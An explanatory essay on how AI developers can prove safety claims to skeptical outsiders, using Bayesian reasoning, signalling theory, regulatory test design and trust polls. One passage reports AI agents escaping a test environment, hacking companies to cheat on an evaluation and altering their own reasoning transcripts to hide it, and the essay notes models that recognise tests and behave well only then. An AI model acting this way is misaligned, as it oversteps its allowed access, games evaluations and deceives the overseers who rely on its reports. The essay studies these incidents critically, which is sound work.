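# How frontier AI developers can convince skeptical outsiders that their safety and security claims are true

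## What developers claim and why outsiders doubt it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. They make many public claims about the safety and security of these systems, but they hold most of the evidence themselves. Regulators, competitors, foreign governments and the public therefore have to decide how far to believe companies that benefit from being believed. The question of how a developer could convince skeptics has roots in auditing, computer security and arms control, and it has no settled answer.

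In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a model that it said had been "made safe for general use" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A regulator has to decide whether the model is safe enough for the public. A foreign government may care less about the product than about what else the company has built and who could steal it. A rival company wants to know whether the precautions are real, because it has to choose whether to pay for the same ones. A hostile critic who thinks nobody should build such systems yet may read the announcement as advertising. None of them can check the company's claim from the announcement alone.

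Outsiders can also distrust developers' warnings. In September 2026 Uljan Sharka, the head of Domyn, a European AI company that competes with the American ones, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about the dangers of their technology to prop up their valuations before going public. "This is a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation," Sharka told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. The same week, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. In response to Sharka, the two companies said that their fears come from private tests and from models he has never seen. That may well be true, but Sharka cannot inspect this evidence, and outsiders have the same problem with developers' reassurances.

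Some vocabulary is necessary before going further. A model is a program that acquired its behavior from data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. What it acquired sits in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's precautions. A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialized chips, that sets the weights. An evaluation is any activity that measures the properties of a model or of the organization behind it, while verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true. (The last two definitions follow Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*.)

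### Four sample claims

Developers make hundreds of claims. Four of them can stand in for the rest:

- *Identity:* the model that the testers examined is the model now in use.
- *Behavior:* the model will not give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.
- *Security:* a named class of attacker, for instance a well-funded criminal group, cannot steal the model's weights.
- *Absence:* the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

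Identity is the question of whether particular weights, with particular software around them, produced the answer on the customer's screen. It has a yes-or-no answer once the parties agree on what has to match, but most of the difficulty lies in defining "the model". Anthropic launched the June model in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The underlying model is the same, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas. When a question to Fable 5 touches certain topics, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic said happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept the two-name arrangement in November. A tester could therefore study Mythos carefully and still know rather little about what ordinary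 users get.

A claim about how a model will behave is a forecast. It covers every user and every way of wording a request, including ways nobody has thought of yet, so no finite set of tests can check them all. It is also a claim about the whole system, because the weights alone may not satisfy it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The behavior claim for Fable therefore depends on the safeguards Anthropic puts around the model.

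On misuse for hacking, Anthropic wrote in that document, and again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards). How much this shows depends on how thorough the search was. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that its staff got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and obtained feasible plans for attacks, none of them biological, from all four.

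Whether a developer's security claim is true depends on the attacker. Defenses that stop a criminal group may not stop a government, so the claim is meaningless unless it specifies which attackers the defenses can stop. It can also become false without any change at the company if those attackers improve. Security claims are harder to prove openly than the developer's other claims, because a full description of the defenses would help attackers defeat them. The lack of a known theft is weak evidence of security, since a competent thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

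No single document or machine can prove that something does not exist anywhere in a company, because it could always be somewhere else in the organization. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report disclosing an internal system, "Model 2", that was more capable than Mythos 5 and not open to the public, as Sina Tech reported in *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026). The disclosure is to the company's credit, but the report cannot show outsiders that no other undisclosed model exists. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that a company has left out nothing that matters.

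### Three sources of doubt

An outsider may doubt one of these claims for any of three reasons. The developer may be dishonest, it may be honest but wrong, or it may be honest and right about the facts but willing to accept a risk that the outsider would refuse. These reasons are easy to confuse, and they call for different remedies.

A company can mislead outsiders without saying anything false. It can choose which results to publish, soften a bad one, or give testers a better-behaved version than the one it sells. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software behaved differently under test. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers have a structural conflict of interest because they pursue capability, speed and market position while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Under that pressure, they can ask safety teams to narrow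 a review or sign off early. None of this shows that a given company has lied, but it explains why careful outsiders won't accept companies "checking their own homework", however sincere their staff.

The events of summer 2026 are better evidence of error. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own testing. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test, and its later report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports these admissions and includes comments from Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks by altering the transcripts of their own reasoning,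 which means an honest developer can pass on false information that came from its model. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the incidents, so by its own later judgment the earlier estimate had been too confident.

Chan also said that companies often run their newest models in-house before much safety testing and without the safeguards that the public versions have. The evaluations they publish therefore "maybe have not been representative" of how they actually use the models, even if every number is accurate.

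The remaining source of doubt is disagreement about which risks are worth taking, which would persist even if everyone had perfect information. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Someone who sees no value in releasing it quickly could believe every figure in the announcement and still object to the launch. A foreign government could likewise accept that the risk of catastrophe is "low" and still object, because its citizens share the danger and it may earn nothing, while the company earns revenue. Proof cannot settle these disagreements, but it can resolve factual disputes so that the parties at least argue about how much risk is acceptable and who may impose it on whom.

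Each of these reasons for doubt needs a different remedy. If outsiders suspect dishonesty, they need evidence the developer could not have faked or cherry-picked. If they suspect error, they need competent people with different assumptions to check the developer's work, which even a scrupulously honest company needs. If they disagree with the developer's values, they need a say in the decision, which is a matter of politics rather than verification.

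### Verifiable claims

Much of the current discussion starts from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a 2019 workshop and has dozens of authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. AI companies had by then published many statements of ethical principle, and the report argued that principles alone could not earn trust. It noted that airplane passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions around the manufacturer rather than on its publicity about safety.

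Their alternative was the verifiable claim, which they defined as a falsifiable statement "for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely it is to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof. A claim need only be precise enough that it could turn out false, and open to evidence that could change a reasonable person's estimate of its likelihood. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" comes close to meeting this standard. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", which they also list as an example of what developers say, falls far short as written. The four sample claims would meet the standard only if "serious help", the attacker and the size of the training run were defined.

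A company can make its claims precise and easy to verify by claiming very little, as the 2026 audit paper points out. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company thought about safety before a launch, but this would not make anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that some important claims cannot be verified at all. They hoped for well-calibrated trust, meaning confidence in proportion to the evidence, rather than blind faith or blind rejection.

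How much evidence outsiders can gather depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, so the tester can mount stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, or train it further to see what it is capable of. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the company's internal test results. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access. They can use it to catch a model misbehaving and so refute a developer's claim about its behavior, but finding no misbehavior is only weak support for that claim. Black-box tests also can't show that a developer has no undisclosed models,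 since outsiders can't query a model they don't suspect exists.

### Signaling that a system is benign

In 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, the lead author of the 2020 report returned to the subject alone. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, asked what it would take to show outsiders that an AI system, or the organization running it, is not a significant danger to third parties. They would need high confidence in four things:

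1. The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that a thief could.
2. Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use the technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate.
4. It has no present plan to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

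This list is demanding because the word "complete" brings in the absence claim twice, and the fourth condition concerns intentions, which none of the sample claims address. Brundage thought the standard was far higher than any pre-release testing had yet met. Two features of AI make it hard to meet. First, AI is general-purpose, so the same system can do harmless work for one user and harmful work for another, and inspectors can't tell from the system which it will do. Second, companies and armies often have good reason to protect the information that would reassure outsiders, such as trade secrets, private data, and details of their defenses.

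He saw reasons for hope. Hostile states have let each other's inspectors into nuclear weapon facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical plants without exposing the owners' secrets. AI also needs physical inputs, above all chips, which others can track. The essay's research plan has five parts. Researchers would first work out what information could show that an AI project is benign without revealing too much else. Governments would track computing power closely enough that no large illicit project could stay hidden. States would combine the tools of arms control with domestic regulation and reward whistleblowers worldwide, who might expose a secret data center or a company that shows its auditors the wrong model. More research would make all of this easier, and prominent trial runs would test whether it works. The trials would follow the example of the Joint Verification Experiment,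 in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

Brundage added some reservations. His definition leaves out economic harm, so people may still lose their jobs to a benign system. Some armies will prefer to look dangerous, because deterrence depends on it. And a decisive signal may require a party to limit its own future options. This is one form of what theorists call a costly signal, a statement or act that a dishonest party would lose a lot by making or going back on. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that such signals can conflict with privacy and security.

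Some early readers thought the essay had its priorities in the wrong order. It seemed to assume that the coming systems would be safe and that only the proof was missing, but these readers saw a substantial chance that the systems would be dangerous. They argued that developers should first find out whether the systems are safe and make them so, just as a scientist should want experiments that test a theory rather than ones that confirm it. Others agreed that this was the larger problem but replied that a second one, which few people had worked on, would remain: even a developer with excellent evidence has to convince people who do not trust it, without revealing secrets and at an acceptable cost.

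The objection is right about the behavior claim, and the incidents of 2026 strengthened it by showing that developers did not know what their own agents would do. It is much weaker against the identity and absence claims. A company's leaders ordinarily know whether they have run a large training project in secret, so the only difficulty is showing it to others. The objection partly applies to security, because a company can sincerely believe its systems are secure and be wrong. The objection also suggests a useful test, which is to treat any proposed method of demonstration as publicity if it would have given the same result for a dangerous system.

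### Why the question needs more work

Competition is one reason to take demonstration seriously. Two developers might each prefer to spend three more months on testing, provided that the other does the same. But neither can see what the other is doing, and a developer that waits alone loses ground. Each therefore has a reason to skip the extra testing and can guess that the other is reasoning the same way. Brundage expects more corner-cutting wherever rivals lack evidence of each other's conduct, among armies as well as companies. The 2026 audit paper extends the argument to states, where a lack of verified information about a competitor's capabilities can feed an arms race. It also describes a similar problem in markets, where a careless company can issue the same reassuring statement as a careful one while spending far less. As long as buyers can't tell the two apart, the careful company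 earns nothing from its extra spending.

However, good evidence reduces the pressure to cut corners only if it shows that rivals are being careful. Evidence that a rival was cutting corners would increase that pressure, unless somebody could make the rival stop.

Another argument is that most of the existing evidence suits readers who trust its author. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is among the more detailed documents of its kind. Its case on misaligned models has eight numbered claims and a section on limitations, one of which is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. But the steps in the case are judgments such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and one of them rests on the company's experience with its own earlier models. A sympathetic expert can learn a good deal from the report, but a foreign ministry that suspects the company of hiding something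 would still be relying on the company's own account.

Developers disclosed less about the methods behind their safety claims in 2025, even as twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly rating of how much developers disclose, was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on basic information about their models, and none adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is. The paper calls this pattern "evidential inversion" because most of machine learning requires more disclosure for higher-stakes results, so that others can rerun the work, while frontier safety often does the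 reverse. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could help someone build a weapon, and the paper does not ask companies to publish dangerous material.

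## When evidence from an interested party should change a skeptic's mind

When a developer reports that its model passed a safety test, a skeptic has to compare how likely that report would be if the model were safe with how likely it would be if the model were unsafe. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A report with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind, because it is equally likely in both cases. For any other ratio, the skeptic multiplies their prior odds that the model is safe by the ratio to get their new odds. Someone who gives the model a 10% chance of being safe holds odds of 1 to 9, so a report with a ratio of 9 would bring them to even odds, or 50%.

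### How possible dishonesty limits a test

Suppose a test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A skeptic who fully trusted the report would use a ratio of 9.5 and move from 10% to 51%. But suppose the skeptic also sees a probability, d, that the developer is dishonest and would report a pass whatever happened. A pass can then come from dishonesty or from an honest test, and the ratio becomes:

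(d + (1 − d) × 0.95) ÷ (d + (1 − d) × 0.10)

If d is 0.5, the ratio is 0.975/0.55, or about 1.8, and the skeptic's belief rises from 10% to only about 16%. If d is 0.01, the ratio is about 8.7 and belief rises to about 49%.

Improving the test cannot raise the ratio above 1/d, because the top of the fraction can never be more than 1 and the bottom can never be less than d. A perfect test, which passes every safe model and no unsafe one, reaches this limit.

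| Chance of an automatic pass (d) | Test | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ordinary | 1.8 | 16% |
| 0.5 | perfect | 2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | ordinary | 5.0 | 36% |
| 0.1 | perfect | 10 | 53% |
| 0.01 | ordinary | 8.7 | 49% |
| 0.01 | perfect | 100 | 92% |

A developer facing a skeptic at d = 0.5 gains almost nothing by perfecting its test. It would do far better to keep the ordinary test and lower d to 0.1, for instance by letting someone else run the test and publish the result. At d = 0.01, however, a perfect test would add 43 percentage points to the 49%, while complete honesty would add only two.

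d has to cover more than lying. A company might rerun a test until the model passes, or give the testers a better-behaved version. A model might also recognize the test and behave well until it ends, which makes the pass automatic even if nobody at the company has lied. The limit depends on the chance of an automatic pass *when the model is unsafe*, so a skeptic who thinks that dishonest companies are also the most likely to have unsafe models should use a higher d than their general opinion of the company would suggest.

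More results from one source do not help, since a dishonest developer can report ten passes as easily as one. Two sources provide stronger evidence if their dishonesty is independent. If each has a 50% chance of dishonestly reporting a pass when the claim is false, passes from both can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 4, compared with 2 for a single source. Independence is hard to achieve when the developer pays both testers or supplies both with the model.

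When a developer reports a failure, d cancels out of the fraction, because in this model only an honest developer ever does so. The ratio is then 1 to 18 however little the skeptic trusts the company. Admissions like those of summer 2026 therefore deserve more weight than reassurances from the same firms. But this argument assumes that the company would rather report good news, and Sharka's accusation amounts to denying that. If warnings raise a company's valuation, the skeptic should discount them too.

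A pass also carries information about the developer. The skeptic in the first row of the table began with even odds that the company would report a pass regardless. After the pass, that probability should be about 84%, because an honest company with a model that was probably unsafe would most likely have reported a failure. People who grow more suspicious of a company when it announces good results are not necessarily being unreasonable. (Whether real readers discount by the right amount is a matter for experiments.)

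The same calculation can be run backward to find how confident a person must already be for a result to convince them. Robert Matthews and Leonhard Held have developed this method, called reverse-Bayes analysis. Suppose the goal is 95% confidence that the model is safe, or odds of 19 to 1. At d = 0.01, the ordinary test achieves this only for people who already thought the model at least 69% likely to be safe. At d = 0.5, they would have had to start at 91% or higher, so the test convinces only people who were already nearly convinced. A perfect test at d = 0.01 would convince anyone who started above 16%. Stating results this way suits a developer with many audiences because the audiences need not agree on a starting belief, though each must still supply its own d.

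### Statements and silence

Most of what developers tell the public is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker gives up nothing by making and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such talk can convey. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects both of them. In this model, the sender ends up reporting, in effect, only which range the truth lies in.

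To see why, suppose a model's safety runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and a regulator wants to permit exactly as much use as the safety level warrants. The developer always wants 0.1 more than that. If the regulator took precise reports at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to each, and the regulator would learn to subtract it. A choice between two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can still be credible. The regulator responds to each with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Developers below 0.3 prefer the lower response and those above it prefer the higher one, so both report truthfully. Once the developer wants 0.25 more than the regulator does, even these two messages stop being credible, and the developer's statements carry no information.

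So talk is informative between parties who want nearly the same thing, but not very informative in the cases that matter most here. The coarse ratings in developers' risk reports, such as "low" and "very low", look rather like the model's ranges, although honest uncertainty would also produce coarse ratings. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment acquire meaning only if there is a reliable difference in behavior between companies that make them and companies that do not. One of Rosenstock's criteria is fakeability, or how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for.

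If a company can keep quiet but cannot lie, because anyone can check what it says, outsiders can learn a lot from its silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller states that the box contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is full disclosure.

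This reasoning would let a skeptic treat every gap in a safety report as the worst possible news, but it holds only if disclosure and checking are free and the buyers know that the seller knows how many apples there are. Milgrom also assumes that the decision-maker can detect withholding.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the last of these conditions in studying why managers withhold forecasts that would move their share price. If investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. An AI developer can benefit from the same uncertainty. Suppose that half of all models have some dangerous ability, that a test would detect it without error, and that companies publish only good results. If outsiders know that a company ran the test and it publishes nothing, they can be certain that the model has the ability. If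 they think there was a 50% chance that it ran the test, its silence raises their estimate only from 50% to 67%. If they think the chance was 10%, their estimate rises only to 53%.

AI developers are much closer to this situation than to the apple seller's. They run many internal tests, and outsiders have no list of them, which is the completeness problem again. An easy partial remedy is for a company to publish a list of tests before it runs them. Skeptics can then see when a result is missing and hold it against the company.

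Unlike the apple seller, an AI developer can also have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from an outside assessment in November 2026 because, it said, the evidence could help rivals. But less honest companies can give the same reasons.

Developers can lie, but at some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models in which senders can hide information but not lie and models in which they can say anything. In its own model, senders can lie but face a penalty for it. This fairly describes a company whose statements could lead to a lawsuit or a whistleblower's complaint. Such penalties matter to the skeptic because they lower d.

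### Costly signals

A company can also support its claims by doing something that a dishonest company would find too expensive to copy. Michael Spence's classic 1973 account, as Milgrom summarizes it, explains higher education as an attempt by talented workers to show employers their talent. A degree works as a signal because studying is easier for talented workers. If studying were equally hard for everyone, and everyone gained equally from a degree, having one would not show talent.

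An AI developer could use the same principle by offering $1 million to anyone who gets around its model's safeguards. Suppose a company with strong safeguards expects to pay out $2 million in total and one with weak safeguards expects to pay $50 million. If a reputation for strong safeguards is worth $20 million to either, only the company with strong safeguards gains by making the offer. A $20 million gift to a safety charity would cost both companies the same, so it would reveal much less about their safeguards.

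CSET sorts costly signals into four kinds, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether later conduct changes it, and gives AI examples of each.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does afterward | A large investment in testing facilities |
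| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting tools for data-center chips |
| Reducible costs | At once, but later conduct can win some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

The second pair comes from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), a study of signals between states. In its experiments, all four kinds of cost made a sender more credible when they were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

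Signals of the same kind can differ greatly in value. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the scheme to a hard case, in which the United States tries to assure rivals that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper concludes that sunk and installment costs would do little to reassure them. An aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, because trust gives it time to reach a position from which it can attack. It would therefore accept the same costs and wait. Similarly, a new testing laboratory reassures outsiders only if a company that meant to ignore the results would not have built it. A company with a secret project and billions at stake could build one as cover, since it would cost little compared with what the company stands to gain.

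Tying hands works better in principle, because it changes what the sender will want to do later, but it depends on someone being willing and able to punish a broken promise. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Under the revised policy, Anthropic promises delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, so an outsider would find it very difficult to show that it had broken the promise. Other developers' commitments have similar gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

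The same Axios article reports that after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut back its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way, so the refusal is evidence that Anthropic will give up business for some principles, but it isn't evidence that Claude is safe or that its weights are secure.

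Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release and gave access only to selected partners. Holding back a product costs sales, so the decision looks like a costly signal. But it also publicized that Anthropic had built an extraordinarily capable model. A critic who thinks the publicity was worth more than the lost sales will conclude that a reckless company would have done the same. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know what the company expected to lose, and that information is private.

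Patell and Guest describe two further problems, which apply to companies as well as states. Powerful AI could change the stakes so much that a penalty that looks severe today becomes trivial, and the people in charge can change their minds or be replaced. They therefore see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow that the owner gets back if it keeps its word and loses if it doesn't. Nobody has much experience with such arrangements for AI, and the deposit would have to be worth more than the owner could gain by cheating.

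### Designing a test that a bad product should not enter

A regulator can do more than interpret a developer's choices. It can set the rules in advance so that a company with a bad product expects to lose money by applying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with drug trials. A trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs pass it by chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to get back only $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion and the trial is unchanged, the same company expects a profit of $40 million, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and a trial that passes 80% of the effective ones, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

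The remedy is to keep the chance that a bad product passes no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. Tetenov (2016) derived this rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing* and put the cap at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, well above the conventional 5%. The cap is far lower for the most lucrative products. Bates and colleagues estimate that the usual American requirement of two successful trials, at a total cost of $50 million, deters companies from testing a placebo worth $10 billion if approved, but not one worth $100 billion. Under the loosest version of accelerated approval that they consider, even a $10 billion placebo would earn an expected $444 million.

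AI looks more like the lucrative drugs. Suppose an outside evaluation costs a developer $10 million, including the delay, and a release is worth $5 billion. The cap is then 0.2%, and the ordinary test from the earlier example passes 10% of unsafe models, which is fifty times the cap. Any chance of faking the result also counts toward the cap, so d alone would have to be below 0.2%.

A regulator who cannot make the test that strict can make failure more expensive. With the same figures, a deposit of about $544 million, forfeited if the model fails, would remove the expected profit from submitting an unsafe model. A developer with a safe model would lose the deposit 5% of the time, an expected cost of $27 million, but applying would still be well worth it. The deposit would not deter a company that can fake a pass unless the regulator held it after release and could take it if the deception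 were discovered.

Repeated attempts also weaken a pass as evidence. An unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to deter bad applicants who keep testing and choose when to stop. It uses a running score of the evidence that averages at most 1 for a bad product, whenever the applicant stops. A bad product therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200. A regulator that charges $10 million for entry could allow a limited release worth $100 million at a score of 20 and a further release worth $1 billion at 200. A bad applicant can expect at most $5 million from each release, so it cannot expect to recover more than the fee. Likelihood ratios are scores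 of this type. The 1/d limit follows from the same rule, because if an unsafe model passes with probability d, a score above 1/d for a pass would push the average above 1.

In these schemes, the regulator chooses the tests or at least has to approve them. This matters because a developer that picks its own safety tests is in the position of the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, who has to report every finding truthfully but may choose how to investigate. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. It implicates 60% of defendants, exactly half of them guilty. The judge convicts them all, even though nobody has lied, so d is zero, and the judge understands exactly how the investigation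 works.

When this body of work is applied to AI, its weakest assumption is that applicants know whether their product is good. Bates and colleagues' rules screen out companies that know their product is bad. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe will pay the fee and post the deposit, and the incidents of 2026 showed that such beliefs can be wrong. The regulator can rely only on the accuracy of the test to catch these honest errors. The theory also assumes that applicants gain nothing from a product the regulator rejects. A drug company earns nothing from an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model internally.

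### When the parties want different things

A short calculation shows how two parties can agree about the risk and still disagree about a release. Suppose that a release would bring a company 10 units of benefit if the model is safe and that a disaster would cost it 90 units if the model is unsafe. A foreign government would suffer equally from the disaster but would gain only 1 unit from the release. Both have seen all the evidence, and both put the chance that the model is safe at 95%:

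- Company: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5.0
- Government: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 90 = −3.6

The company favors the release and the government opposes it. Each should accept the release only if its confidence exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the benefit. That threshold is 90% for the company and about 98.9% for the government.

This small difference in percentages greatly changes the evidence required. A skeptic who starts at 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 81 to reach the company's threshold and 810 to reach the government's. By the 1/d limit, even a perfect test can achieve the first ratio only if d is below about 1.2%, and the second only if d is below about 0.12%. The government, which gains least from the technology, therefore needs the developer to be about ten times as trustworthy as the company does.

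Differences in starting belief are easier to deal with, and can even help. Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara have extended the theory of persuasion to people who begin with different beliefs. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its model is safe, the regulator is only 10% sure, and both trust the ordinary test with honest reporting. The developer sees about an 87% chance of a pass, and the regulator about 19%. The developer therefore expects the test to raise the regulator's belief from 10% to about 45% on average. The regulator expects no change on average, as anyone who reasons consistently must when predicting their own beliefs. Both have a reason to agree to the test, because each expects the result to support its view. If a developer professes great confidence but refuses a cheap and fair test, it gives outsiders reason to infer that it is privately less confident.

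This works only if the two sides agree on what a pass would mean. If an ally of the company and a critic both start at 10%, but the ally puts d at 0.01 and the critic puts it at 0.5, the same announcement moves the ally to 49% and the critic to 16%. Better evidence about d could bring their estimates closer again, whereas another round of results from the same source would probably move them further apart.

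That remedy would not work for the government in the earlier example, because it already agrees with the company about the facts. A different bargain could change its answer. If a larger share of the benefits raised its gain from 1 unit to 10, its threshold would fall to the company's 90% without any new evidence. Limiting the release would also lower the threshold if it reduced the possible loss. A critic who sees no benefit in the technology has a threshold of 100%, which no finite amount of evidence can reach.

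## Surveys and experiments on whom people believe

Researchers use surveys and experiments to study how much people discount the word of an interested party. Pollsters ask whom people trust. Experimenters attribute the same evidence to different sources, or bring together people who disagree, and measure whether anyone changes their mind.

### Polls on who should judge AI safety

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over the safety of a new model, and Verasight polled the public about the dispute (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 American adults "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Of those surveyed, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

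Other polls asked broader questions. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the US policy group AIPI, asked likely voters to choose between safety standards that companies set and check themselves and standards that the federal government sets and checks. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll on who should test AI systems before release. Public Citizen dates that poll to September 2025. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov ask nearly 52,000 people whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

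| Poll | Sample | Question | Companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who is better trusted to determine whether a model is safe | 14% | 30% | Not offered |
| AIPI | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards | 24% | 62% | Not offered |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should run safety tests (several answers allowed) | 37% | 48% | 72% |
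| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, late 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% (federal) | 43% |

Companies came last in all four polls, and independent experts came first in the two polls that included them as an option. Verasight's and AIPI's respondents could not choose independent experts, so they may have preferred the government largely because it was not the company.

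Most Americans have little confidence in either AI companies or the government when asked about each separately. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", while 67% had little or none in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the companies, and 5% in the government. AI experts are not much more trusting. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 55% of them had little or no confidence in companies.

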